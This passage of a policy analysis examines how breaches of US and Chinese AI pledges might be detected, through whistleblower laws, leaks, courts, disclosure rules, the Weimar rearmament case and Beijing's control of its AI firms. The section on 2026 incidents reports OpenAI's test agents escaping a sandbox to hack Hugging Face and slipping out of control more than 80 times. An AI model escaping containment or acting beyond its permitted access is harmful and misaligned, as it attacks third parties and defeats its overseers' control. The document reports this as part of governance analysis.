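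The article appeared after the CIA had ended Clear Vision but before the National Security Council had given final approval to the anthrax experiment, so it could still affect only the second project. It also gave foreign governments information that Washington had just declined to provide formally. That summer, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare such sites and open them to inspectors. Officials told the Times that the wish to keep these projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection, though a Pentagon spokesperson denied it.

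### Finding someone to tell

AI companies have sometimes tried to keep their employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The terms also barred signatories from mentioning the promise. OpenAI released former employees from these agreements within days. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, whereas much of what worried them was legal.

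AI pledges have the same problem, because a company that ignores one has usually done nothing illegal unless a legislature or regulator has turned it into domestic law. Three measures deal specifically with AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. U.S. senators from both parties introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

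| | What an employee can report | Who receives the report | Breach of a pledge alone | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Outside | No right to disclose |
| Federal bill | Violations of federal law involving AI, unaddressed dangers to the public or national security, and security lapses that could let foreigners obtain the technology | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, managers | Inside only if it also fits one of these categories | No right to disclose to the press |
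| EU reporting tool | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | The AI Office | Outside | The Act excludes military and national security systems |

SB 53 is narrower than the table suggests. It gives special protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across an undeclared training run may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers breaches of statutes and regulations. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An employee would therefore probably get no protection from SB 53 for reporting that a firm had exceeded an agreed ceiling with an apparently harmless model, or had done so at the federal government's request.

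The federal bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and it would protect someone who reported an unaddressed danger to national security even if the company had broken no law. A lawyer could argue that breaching a pledge to China creates such a danger because it might lead China to abandon its own limits. A court might not accept this argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that names international commitments.

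The EU's tool accepts anonymous reports. When the tool launched, the European Commission said that from August 2026 the whistleblower directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive can also protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed, which neither American measure does. But European law would do little for an engineer fired by a San Francisco company.

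The protected channels in the United States all lead to managers or public officials. Reports through these channels help the government find out what its own firms are doing, so they should reduce unauthorised violations. They help much less with violations the government ordered, because the federal officials who receive the reports work for that government. A state attorney general or a member of Congress from the other party might still pursue the matter.

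Someone who works on a classified programme has even fewer options. *National Security Whistleblower Reform is a Sticky Wicket* (Joseph, Poznansky and Spaniel, 2019) explained that national security employees are not covered by the laws that let other federal workers take complaints to an independent outside body. Congress passed a separate law for the intelligence agencies in 1998, but it provides no legal remedy against retaliation. President Barack Obama added an appeal to a panel of inspectors general in 2012, but the agency head can review the panel's decision.

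An employee who gives up on these channels and talks to a reporter risks prosecution under the Espionage Act. According to *The Public Interest Defense* (Thoelecke, 2026), the Act treats motive as irrelevant, so a defendant cannot argue in court that the disclosure served the public. A 2022 reform bill would have required prosecutors to prove intent to harm the United States or help a foreign government, but it failed, and it would not have protected people with security clearances. Employees therefore have the least protection in classified work, which is where a democracy would probably choose to cheat.

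### Being believed and getting published

Grimes's formula assumes that one leak is enough to end a secret. Hagen's best evidence against this comes from the NSA. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little happened. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden did, and Drake was later prosecuted. In Hagen's view, Snowden was different because he had proof. Similarly, a group that included an employee of the Public Health Service sent an editorial denouncing the Tuskegee study to two national newspapers, and neither took it up.

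An AI engineer could bring proof too, such as the logs of a forbidden training run, but copying them may break the law or a contract. Without documents, an outsider often cannot check a claim about a secret programme. Joseph and colleagues think this is why Congress has repeatedly failed to protect national security whistleblowers. Investigators could check an allegation only if the executive branch showed them its secrets, and a law that protected uncheckable claims would encourage false ones. The argument is weaker for AI than for most intelligence work, because a large training run leaves traces outside the programme, such as chip purchases and electricity bills, which a reporter with a tip about a particular data centre could look for.

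Editors may delay a story even when they believe it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to monitor the international calls and emails of people inside the United States without court warrants. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of The New York Times learned of the programme from officials who doubted that it was legal, and they had a draft ready before the presidential election of November 2004. Administration officials told the paper's editors that publication would alert terrorists and damage a valuable programme, and the editors held the story for more than a year. They changed their minds after further reporting, when Risen was about to reveal the programme in a book. Bush asked the publisher and the executive editor in person not to publish the story, but it appeared on 16 December 2005.

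Four years had passed since the programme began, and the Times was responsible for at least one of them. A one-year delay would use up the 12 months that the leading country has, in Gan's example, to respond to a secret advance begun on the first day of a pause. The government had no legal order against the paper and relied on persuasion, which worked because the editors took the security argument seriously. Editors might do so again if officials told them that a secret AI project was keeping the country ahead of China. But the episode embarrassed the Times, and a single newspaper is less able to hold back a story than it was in 2004, because a source can now take documents to several outlets at once or put them online.

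The source may also face serious consequences. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who called the Times from a subway station in 2004, spent years under investigation, though prosecutors never charged him.

### How foreign governments read a leak

The biodefence story reached the Russian government, and within a day Alexander Gorbovsky, a senior official at its Munitions Agency, said that developing a new strain of anthrax would violate the ban, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). He did not have to wonder whether the story was true, because the White House had already acknowledged the research while insisting that it was purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001). A free press can quite often draw out such an acknowledgement, because an elected government finds it hard to refuse all comment once a major newspaper has published the details,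 and its answer may confirm much of the story.

But the disclosure had little effect. Brugger found that European governments said nothing in public, although one European official worried that other countries could now more easily pass off their own weapons work as defensive. Leonard expected the matter to fade because, he said, arguable violations seldom become big issues unless some party takes them up for unrelated reasons. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article and drew attention away from it. Detection usually means uncovering the facts, and reporters had done that, but other governments still had to decide whether the facts amounted to a breach and whether it was worth a quarrel.

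A rival also has to allow for reports that are wrong. Rotblat feared that hoaxes and trivial complaints could swamp a system of citizen reporting, and that a government planning to cheat might arrange this. In an open country, other reporters, courts and the accused company can all test a story in public, so they have a fair chance of exposing a false one. But this takes time, and a rival with only a few months to respond may have to act before they finish.

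### Whistleblower clauses in a treaty

A treaty could let insiders reach the other side without going through a newspaper. Rotblat quoted a clause that the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had drafted for a disarmament plan around 1960. It required anyone who knew of a violation to report it to a United Nations inspection service, offered rewards, gave informants and their families asylum, and forbade governments to punish them. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of one million dollars, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information proved false. Lewis Bohn, another early advocate, wanted every member state to make it a crime to conceal a violation from the inspectors.

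Recent proposals for AI also rely on insiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a pact, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation and restrict some research. The pact would rely partly on whistleblowers to help find hidden chips and forbidden research. Scher's 2026 catalogue proposes secure, anonymous channels for them, with rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

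Rotblat would have objected to two of these features. He thought that large rewards could encourage false reports, and he wanted inspectors to ignore anonymous ones. Scher's approach seems better suited to AI, since few engineers would put their names to an accusation against their own government, and an inspector who learns the address of a suspicious data centre can check it without knowing who sent the tip. If the treaty doesn't let inspectors in, a rival would have to judge anonymous reports only by the documents they include.

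None of the three American and Chinese promises of 2026 came with an announced channel of this kind. An American who told Beijing about a classified AI project would be committing a serious crime, even if the project clearly broke the pledge. Rotblat proposed writing the duty to report into each country's law, so that informing an international body would no longer count as treason. Both governments would find that hard to accept. Asylum would require less of them domestically, since the country that receives the informant provides it. Scher would extend it to the informant's family, which matters most for defectors from closed states, where the authorities can punish relatives who stay behind.

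## Courts, legislatures and required disclosures

Courts, and sometimes legislatures, can compel people to reveal what they would rather keep quiet, whereas whistleblowers and reporters can pass on only what somebody chooses to tell them. Disclosure laws can make companies publish facts about themselves even if no one has complained. Foreign governments can read most of this information for free.

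### How a lawsuit brings out hidden conduct

An American civil case produces information in stages. The plaintiff must first show standing, which in federal court means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. If the judge lets the case proceed, each side can demand the other's relevant emails, messages and files in discovery. Each can also question witnesses under oath before the trial in depositions, where lying is perjury. The trial and the judge's rulings are normally open to the public.

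Almost nobody would have standing to sue over a broken AI pledge. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts will not enforce even a ratified treaty unless its terms or a statute make it domestic law, and the pledges of 2026 are not treaties. A plaintiff would need some other grievance, such as having been misled as an investor or hacked as a company. Secrecy makes it harder to sue. In February 2013, less than four months before Snowden's documents appeared, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups behind it could not show that the agency was intercepting their own communications.

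California's Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but the state's attorney general can sue without any such loss. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under this law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by describing AI agents breaking into outside computer systems, and its footnotes cite The New York Times, BBC News and ABC News. A rival could already have learned of these incidents from the news and would learn more only if the case reached discovery.

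### What *Musk v. OpenAI* revealed

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and donated $38 million. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. His donations allowed him to claim that he had been harmed. Musk also owned a competing developer, and OpenAI argued that he sued mainly to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The evidence is no less useful to a foreign observer because of such motives, and a wealthy competitor will pay for years of discovery that a laid-off engineer could not afford.

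Some facts became public only because of the case. Brockman testified that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court also released his private diary. In 2017 he had written that he could not say he was committed to the nonprofit, because that would prove to be a lie if OpenAI became a different kind of company three months later. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of what someone privately intended while others were relying on a promise.

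The testimony most relevant to AI pledges came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. The Wall Street Journal had published a version of this story in 2025, but the deposition added a named witness testifying under threat of perjury. That makes the story easier to believe, which matters because several earlier whistleblowers failed when people did not believe them.

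The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their word. After two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, Scripps News reported. The safety-board episode dated from 2023 and came up in court in 2026, far outside the 12-month deadline in Gan's example. The lawyers also asked only about matters relevant to Musk's claims, which concerned a charity and did not require them to establish how large OpenAI's training runs were.

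### What the law makes developers disclose

Disclosure laws require companies to disclose information even when no one sues. According to Fortune (2026), California's SB 53 requires developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The California Legislature exempted those reports from the state's Public Records Act.

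One provision of the EU's AI Act is much closer to what a ceiling on training would need. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The Act gave the Commission power to fine such developers, from August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

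| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | What a rival can read |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53) | The public | The text, with any redactions |
| Critical safety incident report (SB 53) | California's emergency office | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use (SB 53) | California's emergency office | Nothing directly |
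| Notice of a model above 10²⁵ operations (AI Act) | European Commission | The Commission's list of such models |
| Serious incident report (AI Act) | The EU's AI Office | Nothing automatically |

The reports most useful to a rival go to officials in confidence. SB 53 also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or the national security of the United States, and the national security exception could easily cover a breach of a promise to China. The European notice covers models that developers put on the European market, so a developer that trained a model only for the Pentagon would not have to submit one.

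Companies can also use the courts to resist disclosure. In December 2025, Musk's xAI sued to block a separate California law that makes developers describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

### Alleged breaches of company promises

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and be open about how they applied them. These commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, a Google executive told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and so had no report yet. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw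 a breach of Google's public commitments. Google then published a short document, which one governance expert called "meager". In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust", and Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring the Seoul commitments, according to Fortune (2025).

The second case tested SB 53 within weeks after it took effect. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, Altman said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The watchdog group The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level and that the company did not seem to have applied them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said it needed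 the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this one could not. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In both cases outsiders noticed within weeks without an insider's help, because anyone can see that a report is missing or compare a published framework with what the company later does. But both disputes concerned documents that the companies had promised to make public. The worst AI incident of 2026 was a harder test because it involved hidden conduct.

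In July hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. California's disclosure law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED explained that the law covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The incident became public because the victim announced it, but if a company quietly exceeded a training ceiling, there would be no such victim to expose it.

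OpenAI let in outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but it set the terms. Mission Local reported that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had handled the incident.

### Hearings, subpoenas and information requests

Legislators soon found that SB 53 had a gap. At a hearing in Sacramento on 10 August, an official from the emergency office testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

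ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) that senators from both parties had demanded information from OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that one of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. A senator's letter has no legal force unless a committee backs it with a subpoena. Mission Local wrote that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

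State attorneys general have more power. In August a group of them told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, City & State PA (2026) reported. Alabama then opened its own investigation, and OpenAI promised to give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California went furthest, with Attorney General Rob Bonta issuing subpoenas and, on 16 November, suing OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleged that the company had otherwise answered with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*,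 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory has, and that OpenAI would keep sharing information with Bonta's office (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

No judge has yet tested Bonta's allegations. Still, a state official obtained a damaging number from a reluctant company and published it four months after the attack, which is slow for a hacking incident but within Gan's 12 months. The disclosure happened because California had no interest in keeping OpenAI's secret. The federal government might have had such an interest if it had ordered the conduct.

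Anyone, including a foreigner, can also request records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act does not cover companies' own files, and it lets agencies withhold classified material and confidential business information. In 2002 Congress barred intelligence agencies from answering requests from foreign governments or their representatives. The Chinese government can read whatever an American reporter obtains, but agencies can withhold the same kinds of material from the reporter.

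### What American courts keep hidden

The strongest barrier in court is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a case if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows sued after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the families saw it half a century later, they found evidence of poor maintenance and almost nothing about the equipment.

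The AT&T surveillance case shows how an elected legislature could protect an AI company that broke a pledge at the government's request, even after a free press had published the main allegation and an independent judge had let a lawsuit proceed. After Mark Klein, the technician, came forward, customers sued AT&T for helping the NSA. The government invoked state secrets, but in 2006 the judge refused to dismiss the suit. In 2008 Congress gave cooperating companies retroactive immunity, and the judge dismissed the case the next year. A related suit against the NSA itself began in 2008 and ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful.

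Classified contracts are even better protected. In a 2011 case over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should generally leave both sides where they are when secrecy makes the merits of such a dispute impossible to judge. A company can still make some disagreements over military AI public, as Anthropic did by suing the Pentagon, but a contractor content with a secret project has no reason to sue.

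Ordinary commercial cases can also end in private, and companies that fear what discovery will reveal can pay to settle. Musk's AI company sued Apple over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices and then settled. A Texas federal court refused to let even OpenAI see the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

### What Chinese courts publish

In 2013, China's Supreme People's Court opened a national website for judgments, which came to hold well over 100 million documents. Scholars and foreign reporters used it to study corruption and political prosecutions. The number of documents published each year then fell from a reported 19 million in 2020 to about 5 million in 2023. That December, a leaked notice described a new database that only court staff could search. The court cited privacy and security, and said it would keep publishing.

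Even the full database would have told a rival little about a broken AI pledge, because the site's rules excluded cases involving state secrets. Chinese litigants have no equivalent of American discovery, so lawsuits seldom produce large volumes of internal email. China's Administrative Litigation Law also stops citizens from suing over acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. Commercial judgments could still help a rival monitor companies, for instance by exposing a dispute over undeclared chips. For violations ordered by the leadership, Chinese courts add almost nothing to the probability of detection.

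American courts add more transparency, but for classified work the difference is smaller than their general openness suggests. It can be very small, as it was in Germany in the 1920s.

### Weimar Germany's secret rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks and military aircraft. Germany was a parliamentary democracy with competitive elections and a lively press, but its army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, had the aircraft maker Junkers build planes near Moscow, and kept illegal reserves at home. Some chancellors and ministers knew of parts of this and let it continue, so these breaches count as ordered violations.

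On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian described the cooperation, including shipments of Soviet-made shells to Germany, and the Social Democratic paper Vorwärts then reported it too. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, laid out the evidence in parliament while nationalist deputies shouted that he was a traitor. Much of his information came from Junkers, which had lost money in Russia and had circulated a memorandum to deputies during its quarrel with the army. The next day parliament voted the government out by 249 to 171.

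A contractor with a grievance, a foreign correspondent, an opposition newspaper and a legislator together exposed a secret military programme, but the exposure did not end it. The next cabinet was further to the right and kept the same defence minister. A secret tank school opened near Kazan in 1929, and the Lipetsk school stayed open until 1933.

Foreign governments did very little. On 12 December, nine days after the Guardian's article, the Allies had agreed to withdraw their arms inspectors from Germany by the end of January 1927, and they kept to that date after Scheidemann's speech. They already knew of many violations from their inspectors' reports. Britain and France had signed the Locarno agreements with Germany in 1925, had just welcomed it into the League of Nations, and did not want to wreck the reconciliation over breaches that still looked small. In December 1932 they went further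 and accepted in principle Germany's claim to equal rights in armaments. Even a high chance of detection will rarely deter a government that faces such small penalties when exposed.

German courts punished people who exposed the programme. In 1928 the Supreme Court in Leipzig convicted two journalists, Berthold Jacob and Fritz Küster, over an article showing that illegal temporary soldiers were among the victims of a drowning accident. The judges rejected the argument that revealing unlawful conduct could never harm the state and held that citizens owed loyalty to their own country, which meant that a violation of the treaty could be a legally protected secret.

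The same court applied that reasoning to Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly Die Weltbühne. In March 1929 he had published Walter Kreiser's article about hidden military aviation, which drew partly on a parliamentary committee's records. After a closed trial, the court sentenced both men in November 1931 to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served seven months before an amnesty, and the Nazis arrested him again in February 1933. He won the Nobel Peace Prize while in their custody and died in 1938.

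### When open institutions expose a violation and when they protect it

Germany's institutions were open enough to reveal the violation, but they also protected it, because most Germans thought the Treaty of Versailles was unjust. Judges could treat disclosure as treason, and politicians could survive being exposed. Americans have no such grievance against an AI pledge that their own government chose to make. But if relations with China worsened, many might see a secret AI project as prudent and the engineer who revealed it as a traitor. The pledge would then lose its domestic defenders at about the time the government was most tempted to break it.

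Courts and legislatures expose violations best when the violator is a company and someone with legal power wants the facts, as Bonta did. Such cases give a rival reason to raise its estimate of d_b, the probability of detecting an unauthorised violation. It should raise its estimate of d_a, the probability of detecting an ordered violation, much less, because a government can classify the work, invoke state secrets and prosecute the source. A domestic law that made the pledge binding on federal agencies, and let a court enforce it without proof of personal injury, would narrow the gap between d_a and d_b. But Congress would have to keep the law in force after a violation came to light, and it did not do so with the surveillance rules that AT&T's customers had relied on.

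## How China's government directs its AI firms

Chinese officials seldom need a court to change what an AI company does. They can delay a product, question the company's founder or call its chief executive, and companies very rarely challenge them in court. These powers mainly lower b, the probability of an unauthorised violation. But officials can stop only what they know about, and they learn much more from some of their methods of control than from others.

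| Means of command | What it lets officials see | What it lets them stop |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing | Finished models, test results, and training data on request | Release to the Chinese public |
| Party committees | Whatever members inside the firm learn and pass on | Little directly, though they can warn managers and higher officials |
| Small state shareholdings with special rights | Board papers | Major investments and senior appointments |
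| Procurement and subsidies | How firms use public money and data | Publicly funded work |
| Exit bans | Answers given under questioning | Foreign travel by founders and key staff |
| Review of foreign investment | The owners, technology and data behind a deal | A sale to foreigners, even after it closes |
| Informal instructions | Whatever firms report back | Almost anything officials already know about |

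### Registration, Party committees and golden shares

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, set up a compulsory register of algorithms in 2022 and later adapted it for generative AI, according to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could sway opinion, it must assess the model's security and file the results. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to draw at least 1,000 test questions from a larger bank, and the model must answer at least 90 per cent of them acceptably. Most of the 31 risks listed in the standard concern the text a model produces, such as subversive or discriminatory content.

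A bigger problem for an AI pledge is that developers have to register a model only when they offer it to the Chinese public. The 2023 rules exempt other research and development, so a developer could train a model far above an agreed ceiling on computation, use it only inside the company and never file anything. Inspectors may ask a provider about its training data and algorithms, but the rules set no threshold at which it must report how much computation it used. Beijing therefore has rather little knowledge of what is running in the data centres, even though registration gives it firm control over what reaches Chinese users.

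The Communist Party has its own channel into companies through the Party organisations that its constitution calls for in any firm with at least three Party members. In state-owned enterprises, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In private firms, its formal job is to guide the company and supervise its compliance with the law. How much a committee learns about the company's work probably depends on who sits on it. A secretary who also runs an engineering department will know about a large training run, but one who mainly organises staff activities may not.

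The state owns little of these companies. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) examined 15 firms that the science ministry had named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. Using annual reports, company websites and official announcements, they found that the state's average stake was 6.17 per cent as of December 2024. They write that three firms have any state equity, but their table shows five. The state's 41.6 per cent stake in Hikvision, a surveillance company, makes up nearly half of the 15 stakes combined.

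The Chinese state can influence a company through a minority stake. A subsidiary of the state-owned carrier China Mobile nominates a director to the board of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and to the committee that advises on its strategy. In other companies the state holds a "golden share", often just 1 per cent, with special rights such as a veto over investments and executive appointments. A fund that the cyberspace regulator controls has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. In 2021 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sold 1 per cent of its main Chinese subsidiary to a state-backed entity, which filled a board seat.

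A director with a veto could block the purchase of a data centre, but a training run on chips the company already has may never come before the board.

The 6.17 per cent figure can miss golden shares, because Cheng and Lim generally measured equity in the parent company, while the golden shares they describe are in subsidiaries. Tencent therefore appears in their table with no state ownership. The list of champions also predates the rise of DeepSeek and Moonshot and leaves out ByteDance. Cheng and Lim also cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which only five founders or controllers had no formal connection to the party-state.

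### Influence through money

Cheng and Lim argue that Chinese AI policy is less coercive than outsiders assume. The central government sets goals, and local governments mostly pay firms to pursue them. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for research and training models. Guizhou, a poor inland province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, attracted data centres from Tencent and Alibaba with cheap electricity and land. Local officials compete for such projects because their promotion depends partly on growth and on visible progress in the sectors Beijing favours.

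Cheng and Lim draw on corporate constitutions, procurement contracts, policy documents, press reports, and case studies of firms such as Baidu and Huawei. They do not try to measure outcomes, and they acknowledge that public information cannot capture every channel of state influence. This gap affects their comparison of money with coercion, because public documents record subsidy schemes but not threatening telephone calls. They also studied a period when the state and the firms mostly shared the goal of more AI. A ceiling on training would require officials to make companies do less, and subsidies are poorly suited to that.

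Procurement has a similar limit. A government that buys software can inspect how the supplier uses official data and cancel the contract. Cheng and Lim found that Chinese contracts tightly restrict such data, and that firms often rely on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. A developer that depends less on the state for sales or data has less to fear from losing its business. Public money probably has more effect on hardware. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

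### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

The leadership can treat companies harshly when it chooses not to persuade them. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the financial technology company that Jack Ma founded, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined its affiliate Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year. The government also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history.

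Chinese firms sometimes ignore informal instructions from the government, at least when they can treat them as mere suggestions. According to The Wall Street Journal, the cyberspace regulator suggested in 2021 that the ride-hailing company Didi delay its New York listing, but Didi went ahead. Within days, the regulator opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. Executives at other Chinese firms saw what happened to Didi, which must have made defiance look riskier.

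The campaign also showed how much the government's willingness to control companies can change. Carnegie links the crackdown to a period of confidence, when growth was strong and China seemed to be leading in fields such as facial recognition. After growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared, the government eased off to help its companies catch up. An AI pledge needs steady enforcement for years, even when enforcement would hold those companies back.

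### The orders to stop buying Nvidia chips

The best evidence of the government's control over AI firms comes from instructions that harm their business, since firms will obey almost any instruction that doesn't. In September 2025 the cyberspace regulator told Alibaba, ByteDance and others to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that firms can adapt for AI, and to cancel their orders. The sources for Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) asked for anonymity because the government had not made the decision public. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

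The next order was harder on Chinese companies. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip. Within weeks Chinese officials had asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described Chinese demand at the time as "very high".

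The best evidence of obedience comes from the seller. Nvidia is a listed American company and faces heavy penalties if it misstates its sales.

| When | What Nvidia reported about China |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | It could ship $2–5 billion of H20 chips, an older model, in the quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved |
| November 2025 | It had been unable to do meaningful business there in the quarter |
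| May 2026 | It had earned nothing from the H200 |
| November 2026 | It had sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation chips in the quarter, then stopped shipping |

The first two rows, from Fortune (2025) and Oninvest's *Nvidia reported record revenue and beat Wall Street expectations. AI stocks rose*, are weak evidence of Beijing's command over its firms, because Washington was also restricting sales. By May 2026 Washington had approved the H200, and The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, attributed the missing sales to Beijing. It also reported that China had just moved to block an Nvidia gaming chip.

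Chinese firms still wanted Nvidia's H200s. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The planned total was under 200,000, less than half of what firms had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). The firms, which together wanted more than 400,000 chips, had gone without them for half a year while their American competitors bought as many as they could get.

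But Beijing also relented. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to ease a shortage of computing power for training while still pursuing self-sufficiency. In August ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received 10,000 H200s each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000, and Beijing required them to keep most of these outside mainland China. The companies could therefore still get much of the computing power they wanted, but in foreign data centres that Chinese inspectors cannot easily visit.

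Officials used the application process to learn about the companies' plans. In September the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report how many of another new Nvidia chip they intended to buy, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). A government that licenses imports case by case learns fairly well who has which chips, at least those imported legally.

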